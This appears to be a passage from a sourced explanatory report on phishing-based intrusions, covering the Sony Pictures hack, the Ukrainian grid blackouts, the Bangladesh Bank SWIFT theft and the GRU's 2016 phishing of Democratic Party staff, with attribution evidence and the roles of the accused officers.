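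The hackers alerted reporters to each release, and the reporters searched the files for stories. The emails of Amy Pascal, the studio's co-head, did the most damage, including those in which she joked about which films President Obama might like. Sony's lawyer warned 40 news organisations not to use the material, but many used it anyway. Once the attackers had the data, this part of the operation needed very little technical skill, and journalists did much of the work of finding the damaging material.

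On 8 December the group first mentioned *The Interview* publicly, demanding that Sony stop showing "the movie of terrorism". On 16 December it threatened cinemas that showed the film and told people to remember 11 September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no credible intelligence of a plot, but the five largest American cinema chains refused to show the film. On 17 December Sony cancelled the planned release on 3,500 screens and said it had no other plans for the film.

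Two days later Obama said the studio had made a mistake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Sony Pictures Entertainment* lists the attack as the first cyber incident that a US president formally condemned. On 24 December Sony released the film online after all, and more than 300 cinemas showed it the next day. By June 2015 it had made more than $40 million online and $12 million in cinemas, but the studio still lost money on it.

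Sony put its out-of-pocket costs at $41 million by the end of March 2015. Steinberg and colleagues estimated a total of $155 million to $175 million, more than half of it from write-offs of $82 million to $95 million on other films. Film studios write off films in ordinary years too, and Sony's films had been performing badly before the hack, so this estimate is much less certain than Sony's figure. It also leaves out the harm to the people whose records the hackers published.

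### The attempts on AMC Theatres

The group had started trying to break into a cinema chain two weeks before it publicly threatened cinemas. On 2 December an account that the FBI links to the attempts on Sony sent spear-phishing emails to two employees of AMC Theatres, one of the chains due to show *The Interview*. On 3 December five AMC employees received messages from an address in the name of a real colleague. One recipient had listed art as an interest on social media and was offered a screensaver of the sender's drawings. The file had a password, which can stop anti-virus software from scanning its contents. More emails with malicious attachments followed on 11, 13 and 14 December.

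Shields wrote that the FBI had found no evidence, from AMC or anywhere else, that any of these attempts succeeded. The emails seem at least as well tailored as the one that worked at Sony. But the group made only several attempts in less than two weeks, while at Sony its lures failed for more than three weeks before one employee ran a program. News of Sony's destroyed computers had also been out for a week when the first email reached AMC.

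The group broke into Mammoth Screen, a British company developing a drama series about a nuclear scientist taken prisoner in North Korea, after collecting seventeen staff email addresses and sending invitations on LinkedIn. Defenders found the intrusion and dealt with it. The series never went into production, for commercial reasons unrelated to the hack.

### The insider theory

In December 2014, the security company Norse argued that former Sony employees were behind the attack. According to Fortune (2014), it suspected six people, including at least one whom Sony had laid off in May. Norse argued, among other things, that the malware suggested inside knowledge because it contained Sony's server names and passwords, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014).

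The suspicion was reasonable at the time, because nobody outside the investigation knew how long the attackers had been in the network. If they had been there for two months with a senior employee's credentials, they could have collected names and passwords themselves. Shields interpreted the 10,000 computer names this way.

Dark Reading's *Sony Hacked By N. Korea, Hacktivists, Ex-Employee, Or All Of The Above?* pointed out that the FBI had blamed North Korea for "theft and destruction" without saying how the attackers first got in, which left open the possibility that an insider had given them access. The email of 25 September, which the FBI made public in 2018, largely fills that gap. Norse's executives presented their case to the FBI in a three-hour meeting on 29 December 2014, and the FBI replied the same day that it had "no credible information" implicating anybody else. By mid-2015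 Norse had softened its position, saying that North Koreans had carried out the attack with "some assistance" from former employees, according to Elkind.

That weaker claim is hard to disprove because, as Shields wrote, the wiper destroyed too much for investigators to completely reconstruct the attackers' activities. But the public evidence can be explained without an insider, and Norse has published nothing that outweighs the email and the connections that followed it.

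### The Apple ID emails

A different account of the entry still circulates. In April 2015 Stuart McClure, who ran the security company Cylance, said that the attackers had sent Sony's staff fake emails asking them to verify their Apple IDs. He had searched the leaked emails and found such messages in several inboxes. Tripwire (2015) reported that the recipients in mid-September 2014 included Michael Lynton, the studio's chief executive. In McClure's version, victims typed their passwords into a fake page, and the attackers then used LinkedIn to find out who worked at Sony and tried the same passwords on the company's network.

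Executives did receive fake Apple emails, and people do reuse passwords. But such emails are also common in ordinary crime, so finding them does not show who sent them or that anyone fell for them. eWeek's *Sony Hackers Used Apple ID Phishing Scheme, Researchers Claim at RSA* (2015) reported that McClure himself said he had no definitive first-hand knowledge. Steinberg and colleagues nevertheless presented his theory as how the hackers got in, three years after Shields's affidavit had described a different email.

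The FBI's version is better supported because it rests on Sony's own logs and an infected employee's hard drive, while McClure had only the leaked mail. Stolen Apple passwords could still have helped the attackers later, for example by giving them the senior employee's credentials, but nobody has produced evidence of that. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said only that spear phishing in September was the "likely vector" (remarks reproduced in Wittes, 2015, *FBI Director James Comey's Remarks Today*).

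### North Korea's role

The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December 2014, twenty-five days after the wiper ran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives the FBI's three reasons: the wiper shared code and methods with earlier North Korean programs, internet addresses built into it had been in contact with known North Korean ones, and the tools resembled those used in the 2013 attack on South Korea.

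Many specialists considered this evidence weak, since one group can copy another's code and disguise its own location. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, told Fortune (2014) that the government had spoken too soon. A linguistic analysis suggested that the threats came from a native speaker of Russian. Comey answered that the FBI's behavioural analysts had compared the messages with writing from earlier North Korean attacks and concluded that the same people wrote both. Both judgements are weak evidence, since they rest on short messages in broken English and the FBI did not publish its comparison.

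Comey also said, more usefully, that the Guardians of Peace had normally hidden their location but several times "got sloppy" and connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. Sanger and Fackler (2015) reported in *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, and that what it saw there had been critical in persuading Obama. Their sources were anonymous, and the public could not check either claim.

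The 2018 affidavit set out the connections one by one. Somebody had logged in to several of the fake accounts from North Korean IP addresses. On 5 December, the hacked American server that had held the celebrity photographs in September also sent an email with links to Sony's stolen data, which ties the failed lures to the people who had the files. The successful email is linked less directly. Its sender's false address details also appear in an account used to open a Facebook page, and somebody had accessed that page from a North Korean IP address. The page's user searched for AMC's employees in December.

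Sceptics had also asked why the attackers demanded money first and said nothing about the film until 8 December, ten days after the press had suggested North Korea as a culprit. The affidavit shows that their interest in the film predated those reports, since searches for it and its actors began on 2 September. The group also never leaked *The Interview*, although a copy was on one of the servers it had wrecked. A disgruntled employee would have had little reason to hold the film back, while North Korea wanted nobody to see it. The demand for money remains unexplained but may have been a disguise.

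Someone could in principle have staged all this to frame North Korea, but it is very unlikely, because they would have needed to control computers there for a long time. The "Andoson David" account looked up North Korean state television in June 2013, and the same group of accounts went on to other targets after Sony, including Bangladesh's central bank.

It is much less clear who did what. The U.S. Department of Justice's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks* announced in February 2021 that a grand jury had charged Park, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il as members of North Korean military intelligence units. No court has tested these charges. Shields connects Park to the operation through a chain of email accounts and shared devices, but he does not say who wrote the email of 25 September or the wiper.

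## 2015 and early 2016: Ukraine's power grid and Bangladesh's central bank

Two intrusions that began with plain emails in the first half of 2015 ran for much longer than the one at Sony, where sixty days passed between the phishing email and the wiper. On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and on 4 February 2016 thieves tried to move nearly $1 billion out of the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. Both groups first had to learn to operate specialised systems: the controls of three power companies in the first case, and the software banks use to pay each other in the second.

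### The emails to Ukraine's power companies

The three companies were regional distributors, which deliver electricity from the national network to homes and businesses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, the attackers emailed infected files to the companies' IT staff and system administrators.

The files were Word and Excel documents. When a recipient opened one, a message urged them to enable macros, small programs that an Office document can contain. Enabling them installed a remote-control program called BlackEnergy 3. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Three specialists at SANS, a security training institute, wrote it with E-ISAC, which shares threat information among North American electricity companies. They found no code that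 exploited a software flaw, so updating Office would not have helped.

The same method worked again in October 2016, when a system administrator at Ukraine's State Treasury Service opened an Excel file and enabled its macros, according to the indictment. The attackers then crossed a dedicated connection into the Ministry of Finance, and on 6 December they ran a wiper that stopped about 150,000 electronic payments.

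The emails were probably linked to the blackout, but this has not been proven. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, relies on interviews in Ukraine because the team could not examine the technical evidence. All three companies told the team they had found BlackEnergy, reportedly delivered by phishing emails, but the team did not know whether the program had played any part in the attack. A month later, E-ISAC and SANS thought BlackEnergy had given the attackers their first footholds. The indictment states this as fact without setting out the evidence. None of the three accounts describes another way in.

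BlackEnergy also turned up in many other Ukrainian organisations. E-ISAC and SANS could not tell whether the attackers already intended to cause a blackout when they sent the emails or got the idea after seeing which networks they had entered.

### Learning three control systems

The attackers seem to have recorded keystrokes to steal credentials and then stopped relying on the infected computers. They logged in as real employees instead. A virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote users, connected the office network to the network that controlled the grid, and it apparently did not require a second authentication factor.

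Besides logging in, the attackers had to learn the software that dispatchers use to watch the grid and to open and close circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect a line. Each of the three companies used a different product, and the attackers learned them all. They used the ordinary operator screens, so they didn't need a flaw in any of the products. Some of the preparation required no hacking, because equipment makers had posted detailed lists online of the types of device in use.

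The attackers also wrote new firmware, the software built into a device, that permanently disabled the converters passing commands from the control network to the substations. E-ISAC and SANS were highly confident that the attackers had tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. In at least one company, the attackers found the controls for the backup power supply and scheduled it to switch off, so that the blackout would reach the company's own buildings.

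E-ISAC and SANS date the start of the operation to March 2015, and the indictment dates the phishing to around late spring. The power outage therefore came between six and nine months after entry.

### The blackout

The outages began at about 3:35 p.m. on 23 December. The attackers struck all three companies within half an hour, and company staff told ICS-CERT that several people were operating the breakers remotely. The attackers locked the dispatchers out of their workstations and opened breakers at dozens of substations. The commonly quoted total of 27 substations must be too low, because one company, Kyivoblenergo, alone reported 30.

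Meanwhile, the attackers uploaded the new firmware to the converters so that dispatchers could not close the breakers remotely even if they recovered their workstations. They finished by running KillDisk, a wiper, on office and control computers. The attackers caused the outage by operating the controls themselves. Some early reports blamed BlackEnergy or KillDisk, but E-ISAC and SANS stress that neither program could have caused it.

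Thousands of calls, either automated or made by hired callers, also jammed at least one company's call centre. E-ISAC and SANS later judged that the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers than to stop them from telling the company how far the outage had spread, which was the initial interpretation.

Staff restored power in about three hours at Kyivoblenergo, and within several hours elsewhere, by operating the network manually without its control system. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached a small share of the country's consumers. The companies were still working under constraints when ICS-CERT reported two months later.

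The indictment accuses the same GRU unit, Unit 74455, of a second attack on the grid. The attackers had been inside a transmission company's network since about April 2016, and on 17 December they used Industroyer, a program built to control substation switches and breakers by itself. Kyiv lost part of its supply for about an hour, and the blackout was no longer than the first despite the automation. Slowik (2018) described the first attack as manual, with no malware made for control systems, and noted that the utility began restoring power within 30 minutes in the second.

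### Who did the work in Ukraine

Nobody has said publicly who wrote the emails to the power companies or who opened the breakers. The charges against the six officers mostly concern later operations, but they give some idea of how the unit divided its work. Anatoliy Kovalev, also charged over the 2016 US election, allegedly sent phishing emails in several campaigns, while three others allegedly wrote destructive programs. These roles sometimes overlapped. Artem Ochichenko allegedly both made and sent infected attachments, and Sergey Detistov allegedly wrote part of a destructive program and prepared the servers for a phishing campaign.

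The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses Pavel Frolov of developing components of KillDisk. This is the charge most closely related to the blackout, but the indictment ties this work to the attack on the finance ministry a year later. All six officers are presumed innocent.

The attackers needed enough people to work on three companies at once, including people who understood Windows networks, electricity dispatching and the firmware of industrial devices. There is no public sign that they needed anyone outside the team. They may have hired a service to flood the call centre, but the blackout did not depend on it.

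### Job applications to Bangladesh Bank

The hackers who broke into Sony were researching banks in Bangladesh on 7 and 8 October 2014, while still hidden in the studio's network. Shields's affidavit for the US Department of Justice links the two operations through shared email accounts and similar malware.

On 29 January 2015 one of these accounts sent ten emails to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank. The writer asked for a job and linked to a CV. Two more emails went to ten recipients on 23 February. The group had saved 37 staff addresses and had looked up at least one recipient online, but the text would have suited almost any employer. In August it sent much the same message to staff at other Bangladeshi banks, and in one case the applicant's surname was spelled differently in the text and the email address. These emails only just meet Shields's definition of spear phishing.

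Between 29 January and 24 February, at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. Two belonged to people who had received the email, and the third to somebody on the group's list of addresses. Shields writes only that the links "may have hosted" the malware that first let the attackers in. By March, the attackers had moved to other machines and installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return. It disguised its messages as ordinary encrypted web traffic.

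### The long wait

Shields describes little activity inside the bank between March 2015 and January 2016, but the operation continued elsewhere. On 15 May 2015, somebody opened five US dollar accounts under false names at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a large Philippine bank. Each account received $500 and then went unused for almost nine months.

The hackers also sent fraudulent payment messages from a Vietnamese bank in December 2015 and had access to a Philippine bank other than RCBC from November 2015 to January 2016.

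On 20 January 2016 the attackers installed a second backdoor at Bangladesh Bank. It ran only in the computer's memory, so it was harder to find. Nine days later they moved to the server that handled the bank's messages on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Any instructions they sent from there would carry the bank's real authentication, so the receiving bank would have no technical reason to doubt them.

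The attackers tried at least four times to log in to that server. On one attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange, which they were also targeting. Shields thinks they mixed up two intrusions they were running at the same time. If so, the theft took much less than a year of full-time work, although they spent a year in the network.

FireEye, which investigated the theft, found that the attackers had obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials and logged in briefly several times between 24 January and 2 February as a test. The Reuters reporters Das and Spicer saw its reports. A Bangladeshi police forensics chief told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and had linked its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10 switches.

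### The night of 4 February

The thieves logged in at 8:36 p.m. on a Thursday, according to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) in its lawsuit against RCBC and others. The time was well chosen because Bangladesh's weekend was beginning, it was still morning in New York, and the following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines.

Within two hours the thieves had sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 36 orders to pay out money from Bangladesh's account. The orders gave plausible purposes, such as consulting fees for a power plant and work on a Dhaka transit project. The New York Fed rejected 35 that it could not process because they did not name an intermediary bank. A payment to RCBC had to pass through an American bank where RCBC held an account. The thieves added the missing names and sent 34 again, apparently forgetting one. Das and Spicer instead count 35 orders in each round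 and give a total of $951 million.

The New York Fed then paid five orders worth $101 million. It had no system for detecting fraud in real time. Its staff mainly checked the format and authentication of messages and whether a payment would break US sanctions. The pattern of the orders should have looked strange. Bangladesh Bank had sent only 285 payment orders in the previous eight months, none to an individual, according to a source close to the bank.

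Most of the remaining orders failed partly through luck. The address of RCBC's branch included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. According to Das and Spicer, the match led the Fed's staff to look more closely at the orders, which they found suspicious.

That explanation is incomplete, because the four orders to the Philippines that the Fed paid also contained the word. Timing probably mattered too, since the four payments left between 11:26 p.m. and 12:02 a.m. Dhaka time, while the thieves kept resending orders until about 1 a.m. The Fed's general counsel wrote that staff flagged other orders for review only after the five payments had gone through.

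The fifth payment was $20 million for a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka. The Sri Lankan bank returned the money after noticing that the order misspelled "foundation" and that the sum was unusually large. About a year after their first email, the thieves had $81 million, less than a tenth of what they had requested.

### Hiding the traces

Bangladesh Bank normally printed its SWIFT messages automatically. The attackers' malware disabled the printer and deleted the records of the fraudulent orders from the database. A manager who found no printouts on Friday morning assumed the printer had broken, as it had before, so he did not see the questions the New York Fed had sent about the orders.

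Staff got the messages to print at about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday and realised what had happened. They emailed the New York Fed asking it to stop all payments, but used an address that Fed staff read only on weekdays. The Fed told Bangladesh Bank on Tuesday morning, Dhaka time, that it had alerted the intermediary banks.

The attackers had set the program that deleted the records to be erased at 6 a.m. on Saturday, but the bank's staff shut the server down on Friday, so the instruction never ran and investigators recovered the program. Shields cites the way a companion program erased files as one of the technical links to the group's other intrusions.

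Staff at the Vietnamese bank checked SWIFT messages as PDF files instead of on paper, so the attackers built a different tool. When an employee opened a file containing a fraudulent message, the tool altered the document before displaying it. The attackers had to learn how each bank checked its payments before they could write these tools.

Someone in the group had also studied the payment system. According to Shields, a person using an account accessed from North Korea read a SWIFT user guide, looked up the codes that identify banks and checked the time zone of an intermediary bank. The group's knowledge still had gaps, as the 35 orders rejected in New York showed.

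### Moving the money through Manila

To profit from the theft, the hackers needed people in the Philippines to open accounts with false identity documents, withdraw the money, change dollars into pesos and take the proceeds through casinos. Hackers could not easily do these things from abroad, and Bangladesh Bank argues that sanctions kept North Koreans out of international banking altogether.

Its complaint describes what happened next. The money reached four of the five fake accounts on Friday 5 February. That afternoon somebody moved $22.7 million from one of them into an account that the branch had opened minutes earlier. A remittance company converted much of the money into pesos, and 20 million pesos left the branch in a cardboard box. RCBC staff noticed the suspicious transfers and placed a hold on the accounts that evening, but senior managers lifted it about 45 minutes later. Almost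 all the rest had left the accounts by the end of Tuesday. Much of it went to casinos and to operators who bring in gamblers from abroad, and could largely not be traced after that.

The casinos were a good choice because Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover them. *Bangladesh loses NY lawsuit over $81m cyber heist*, in The Business Standard, reports that a new law covered them the following year and that the Philippine central bank fined RCBC a record 1 billion pesos.

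Bangladesh Bank says that RCBC's staff, up to its president, were knowing accomplices, but it is suing RCBC for its money and has an obvious interest in that version. RCBC dismissed the suit as "a PR campaign", according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Bangladesh wants ‘our people’s money’ back; RCBC calls suit ‘a PR campaign’* (2019). The existence of the fake accounts is better established, since Shields also describes them, but how many people at RCBC knew what they were for remains in dispute.

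No court has settled that question in the civil case. A federal court dismissed the first suit in March 2020 for failing to support a federal racketeering claim, BusinessWorld's *United States court dismisses Bangladesh Bank case vs RCBC, Bloomberry* reported. Bangladesh Bank sued again in a New York state court two months later, and the parties were still arguing over sealed documents in April 2026, according to the New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026).

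About $18 million had come back by August 2016, according to Fortune (2016), which left $63 million missing.

### Was there also an insider?

Some investigators suspected that the hackers also had help inside Bangladesh Bank. Two weeks after the theft, a SWIFT executive wrote to the bank's governor that the evidence "could point to" an outsider working with a malicious insider, but warned that any conclusion was premature. In May 2016 a panel appointed by Bangladesh's government said it suspected some insider involvement but gave no details. A senior police investigator told Das and Spicer that officers were questioning officials only for negligence.

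These suspicions predate the affidavit, which describes the emails, the downloads and the movement through the network without mentioning an insider. As at Sony, an insider may have been involved, but the public evidence can be explained without one.

In 2016 the same group stole about $100 million from an African bank, and Shields describes the change it made to the SWIFT software there as nearly identical to the one at Bangladesh Bank. The money went to accounts in several Asian countries, but the receiving banks returned it when the African bank asked for it back. The group's technical work succeeded in both thefts, but most of the money sent to accomplices in Manila had left the bank there before anyone stopped it.

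## 2016: the phishing of Democratic Party staff

Five weeks after the theft from Bangladesh Bank, officers of the GRU began sending phishing emails to the staff of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. By the end of April 2016 they had copied the mailbox of John Podesta, the campaign's chairman. They had also broken into the networks of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives, and the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body. Over the summer and autumn they published much of what they had taken.

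The GRU entered the DCCC network with a password that an employee had typed into a fake page. It then entered the DNC network with credentials it had captured from a DCCC employee, so this step did not require deceiving anyone at the DNC. The phishing email to Podesta compromised his personal email account. Nothing in the public record connects that account with the entry to either network, although people often describe these intrusions as one "DNC hack" that began with the email to him.

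The most detailed account is *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), a District of Columbia grand jury's indictment of twelve GRU officers. Special counsel Robert Mueller, who brought the case, added dates and figures in his report, which the U.S. Department of Justice published in 2019. No court has tested the charges. Russia dismissed them as "mud-slinging", according to *Russia Indictment 2.0* (Brewington, Fogel and colleagues, 2018), an analysis for the website Lawfare.

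### The Google alert sent to Podesta

Between 10 and 15 March the GRU appears to have sent about 90 emails to addresses at the campaign's domain, according to Mueller. It then began emailing Google accounts used by campaign employees. On 19 March Aleksey Lukashev, a senior lieutenant, and his colleagues sent Podesta an email that looked like a security notification from Google and told him to change his password. The email described a login attempt from Ukraine that never happened, and the senders had disguised part of the wording to get past Google's spam filters, according to Brewington and colleagues.

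Podesta forwarded the email to members of his staff, and the campaign's helpdesk wrongly judged it to be genuine. The exchange is public because WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, later released it with the rest of his mailbox. Security trainers usually advise asking somebody who ought to know, but here the mistaken answer made the email more convincing. Brewington and colleagues write that Podesta then clicked the link. The grand jury does not say who entered the password.

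By 21 March the GRU had copied more than 50,000 emails from the account. The theft took two days and required no malware on anyone's computer. A phishing-resistant login would have defeated the fake page.

The officers hid the fake page's address with Bitly, a service that shortens web addresses. Lukashev was logged in to a Bitly account when he shortened the link sent to Podesta, and this mistake let researchers connect that link with the thousands of others that the same group had created.

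### What the link records show

*Threat Group 4127 Targets Hillary Clinton Presidential Campaign*, which the security company SecureWorks published in 2016, two days after the DNC disclosed its breach, was based on those records. Between October 2015 and May 2016 the group created 8,909 links aimed at 3,907 Google-run accounts. Most of the accounts belonged to people in Russia and other former Soviet states, or to soldiers, officials, defence workers and journalists in the West, and a small share belonged to American political staff.

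| Accounts | Addresses | Links created | Links clicked by mid-June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton campaign | 108 | 213 | 20 (9%) |
| DNC | 9 | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Personal Gmail accounts of people in US politics | 26 | 150 | 40 (27%) |

Links sent to personal accounts succeeded almost three times as often as those sent to campaign accounts. One possible reason is that the group was more persistent with personal accounts, creating nearly six links for each address but only two for each campaign address. People may also be less careful at home, or the group may have chosen its personal-account targets better. The records are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

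SecureWorks told SC Magazine (*Russia behind Podesta hack*) that it could see whether somebody had clicked a link but not whether that person had then given up credentials. The records also omit emails that did not use Bitly, so they do not cover the whole phishing campaign. The grand jury says that the GRU targeted more than 300 people connected with the Clinton campaign, the DCCC and the DNC.

Once the officers had built the system, most of these lures needed little research beyond the target's email address. The campaign used Google's email service, so its staff expected to see a Google login page, and the fake page opened with the victim's address already showing. The group had used the same technique against more than 1,800 accounts in 2015, according to SecureWorks' *Threat Group 4127 Targets Google Accounts*.

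The group still had to find the addresses. SecureWorks found no public trace of 42 of the 108 campaign addresses and suspected that the group had taken them from another source. It may have found them in the address books of accounts it had already stolen. On 27 July the GRU wrote for the first time to 15 accounts at Clinton's personal office, and Mueller could not establish how it had found those addresses, which were not public. It sent the emails within about five hours after Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate, publicly said that he hoped Russia would find Clinton's missing emails. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that his remark prompted the attempt.

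In at least one case the research came after the theft. According to the grand jury, a campaign volunteer's credentials were stolen on 25 March, and Ivan Yermakov, another officer, looked up the volunteer and a second victim on social media three days later. He may have wanted to know whose mail the GRU had acquired. Because phishing emails took little effort to send, it made sense to send many and research only the people who responded.

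### The DCCC employee's password

The officers had been preparing to enter the party's networks since at least 15 March, when Yermakov searched for information about the DNC's network and ran a technical query to identify the devices connected to it. He did the same for the DCCC on 7 April. Mueller noted that this research began before the GRU had credentials for either network, which suggests that it had chosen both as targets rather than simply taking advantage of a phishing email that happened to work.

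On 6 April the officers opened an email account in the name of a real member of the Clinton campaign, with one letter changed. They used it to email more than thirty campaign employees a link that seemed to lead to a spreadsheet about Clinton's popularity. These emails were better tailored than the Google alerts. On about the same day, a DCCC employee received a phishing email, clicked the link and entered her work password. The grand jury does not describe the text of that email, so it may have used a different lure from the spreadsheet.

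The GRU logged in to the DCCC with a DCCC employee's password on 12 April. Brewington and colleagues, in an otherwise careful analysis, describe her as a DNC employee. This easy mistake is one reason the DCCC and DNC intrusions are hard to tell apart in later accounts.

After using her login to get into the network, the officers spent the next two months installing X-Agent, a program the GRU had developed, on at least ten DCCC computers. It could record keystrokes and take screenshots. On 14 April they watched the same employee for eight hours as she worked on fundraising and voter outreach, and collected her messages to colleagues and the passwords she typed. Eight days later they captured another employee's discussions of the committee's finances, along with her own bank details.

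The officers used passwords recorded in this way to move to other machines. They also used Mimikatz, a tool that extracts credentials from a computer, and obtained the credentials of IT administrators with unrestricted access. Mueller counts about 29 compromised computers at the DCCC, almost three times the grand jury's figure. The two figures probably measure different things, since an intruder with an administrator's password can use a computer without installing X-Agent on it.

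X-Agent sent what it recorded to a command-and-control server that the GRU had leased in Arizona. GRU officers called the server the "AMS panel". On 19 April they set up another computer overseas to relay messages between the panel and the infected machines. X-Agent began contacting this relay the next day, so anyone inspecting the DCCC's traffic would have seen the relay's address instead of the panel's. The panel eventually held thousands of files of recorded keystrokes and screens.

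The officers began stealing documents almost immediately. On 15 April they searched a DCCC computer for terms including "hillary", "cruz" and "trump", and copied a folder about the congressional investigations into the 2012 attack on American diplomats in Benghazi. They gathered files into compressed archives and sent them out with X-Tunnel, a second GRU program, which created an encrypted connection to computers outside the network. Mueller estimated that they took more than 70 gigabytes from the DCCC's file server.

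### From the DCCC into the DNC

The two organisations had set up a VPN so that a few DCCC employees could reach DNC databases they needed for their work. On 18 April the officers used X-Agent to capture the credentials of an employee with this access. They entered the DNC's network the same day, six days after their first login at the DCCC.

By June they had access to about 33 DNC computers, where they installed the same programs. On 22 April they compressed several gigabytes of data, including the DNC's opposition research (material a party collects about its rivals). They later moved the data to a leased computer in Illinois.

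Between about 25 May and 1 June, the officers broke into the DNC's mail server and stole thousands of emails from employees' work accounts. These emails made the intrusion famous. During the same days, Yermakov was looking up the commands for managing that kind of server, so he was apparently learning part of the job as he did it. The theft began 49 days after the DCCC employee received her phishing email, whereas Podesta's mailbox had taken two days because his password gave the GRU direct access to the emails it wanted.

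In June 2016, SecureWorks suspected that the phishing links it had found for DNC staff, or something similar, had provided the first foothold in the DNC's network, but it stressed that it had no evidence of this. The attackers did get in by phishing, but through someone at a different organisation. "Guccifer 2.0", a supposed lone hacker whom the GRU invented that month, claimed to have used a zero-day. Brewington and colleagues note that the indictment contradicts this claim. The indictment describes no software flaw at any point between the theft of the employee's password and the breach of the DNC's mail server.

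### Discovery, and what remained afterwards

The FBI had warned DNC staff many times in 2015 and 2016 that hackers were targeting their network or had already entered it, according to the third volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. The 2015 warnings cannot have concerned the GRU's intrusion of April 2016. CrowdStrike, the security company that the DNC hired, found that a second Russian group, which it called Cozy Bear, had been in the network since the summer of 2015. CISA's *Russia State-Sponsored Cyber Threat* lists APT29, Midnight Blizzard and the Dukes as other names for this group. It appears to have worked independently of the GRU, and the indictment does not charge anybody with its intrusion. The GRU itself stole the emails it published.

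Both committees realised in May 2016 that hackers were in their networks, and CrowdStrike took steps in June to remove them. The officers noticed, and on 31 May Yermakov searched for what CrowdStrike had published about X-Agent and X-Tunnel. The next day the group tried to erase its traces at the DCCC. On 20 June it spent more than seven hours trying and failing to reconnect to the X-Agent programs that CrowdStrike had disabled.

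On 14 June the hackers also registered a web address resembling that of a fundraising service that the DCCC used. With stolen DCCC credentials, they altered the committee's website so that it sent visitors to the imitation. Donors could therefore reach it without clicking on a suspicious message.

The clean-up missed a Linux version of X-Agent, which stayed on the DNC's network until about October. In September the officers also gained access to DNC systems hosted by an outside cloud-computing company. These held test versions of the party's voter-analysis programs. The officers made backup copies with the provider's own tools and moved them to accounts they had opened with the same provider. Mueller puts this theft at about 300 gigabytes, more than four times the amount taken from the DCCC's file server. Neither he nor the grand jury explains how the officers got into the cloud account.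 emptywheel's *The Russian Hack*, on a national security blog, notes that the indictment does not cover what they did with the data.

### Who did which part

The grand jury names the officers and describes their jobs in more detail than any public document on the earlier cases.

| Part of the GRU | Officers | Alleged work |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 26165, command | Viktor Netyksho | Commanded the unit mainly responsible for the hacking |
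| Unit 26165, Antonov's department | Boris Antonov, Dmitriy Badin, Ivan Yermakov, Aleksey Lukashev | Antonov and Badin supervised. Lukashev sent phishing emails. Yermakov researched people and networks and helped to hack the DNC's mail server |
| Unit 26165, Morgachev's department | Sergey Morgachev, Nikolay Kozachek, Pavel Yershov, Artem Malyshev | Morgachev supervised. Kozachek developed X-Agent, Yershov helped to test and adapt it, and Malyshev monitored it on the victims' computers |
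| Unit 74455 | Aleksandr Osadchuk, Aleksey Potemkin, Anatoliy Kovalev | Osadchuk commanded. Potemkin supervised a department that ran servers and social media accounts. Kovalev targeted election offices and their suppliers |

In the indictment over the hacking of the Democrats, Lukashev is the only officer who appears mainly as a sender of phishing emails, while four worked on malware. These numbers are at best a rough guide to the effort involved, because the indictment covers only people investigators could identify and says that others took part.

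Yermakov did both deceptive and technical work. He looked up victims on social media, mapped the committees' networks and took part in the theft of the DNC's emails. He and Lukashev belonged to Antonov's department, which handled both phishing and intrusions, while a separate department developed malware. Unit 74455 also did some phishing. In November 2016 Kovalev and his colleagues allegedly posed as a supplier of voting software and emailed infected documents to more than 100 people and organisations that administered elections in Florida.

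The servers and web addresses cost little compared with the staff who ran the operation. The grand jury accuses the officers of laundering a little over $95,000, mostly in bitcoin, to pay for this infrastructure, and they mined some of the bitcoin themselves. They made the purchases through hundreds of email accounts to hide the links between them, but used one account to register both Lukashev's Bitly account and a rented server. They paid for that server from the same online account that funded the first website to publish the stolen emails.

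These details support Brewington and colleagues' view that GRU officers did the phishing themselves rather than leaving it to outside hackers. Setzer (2020), in *Senate Intelligence Committee Releases Final Volume of Russian Election Interference Report*, quotes the committee's finding that President Vladimir Putin ordered both the hacking and the leaking.

### Publishing the emails

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that American officials at first took the GRU's breach of the DNC for traditional espionage, in which agencies usually keep what they steal secret. Hardly any had considered that Russia might use the stolen material as a weapon. Most had learned of the breach from the Washington Post on 14 June. The DNC had itself taken the story to the newspaper, which reported that no financial, donor or personal information appeared to have been taken. The next day Guccifer 2.0 posted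 what purported to be a list of DNC donors.

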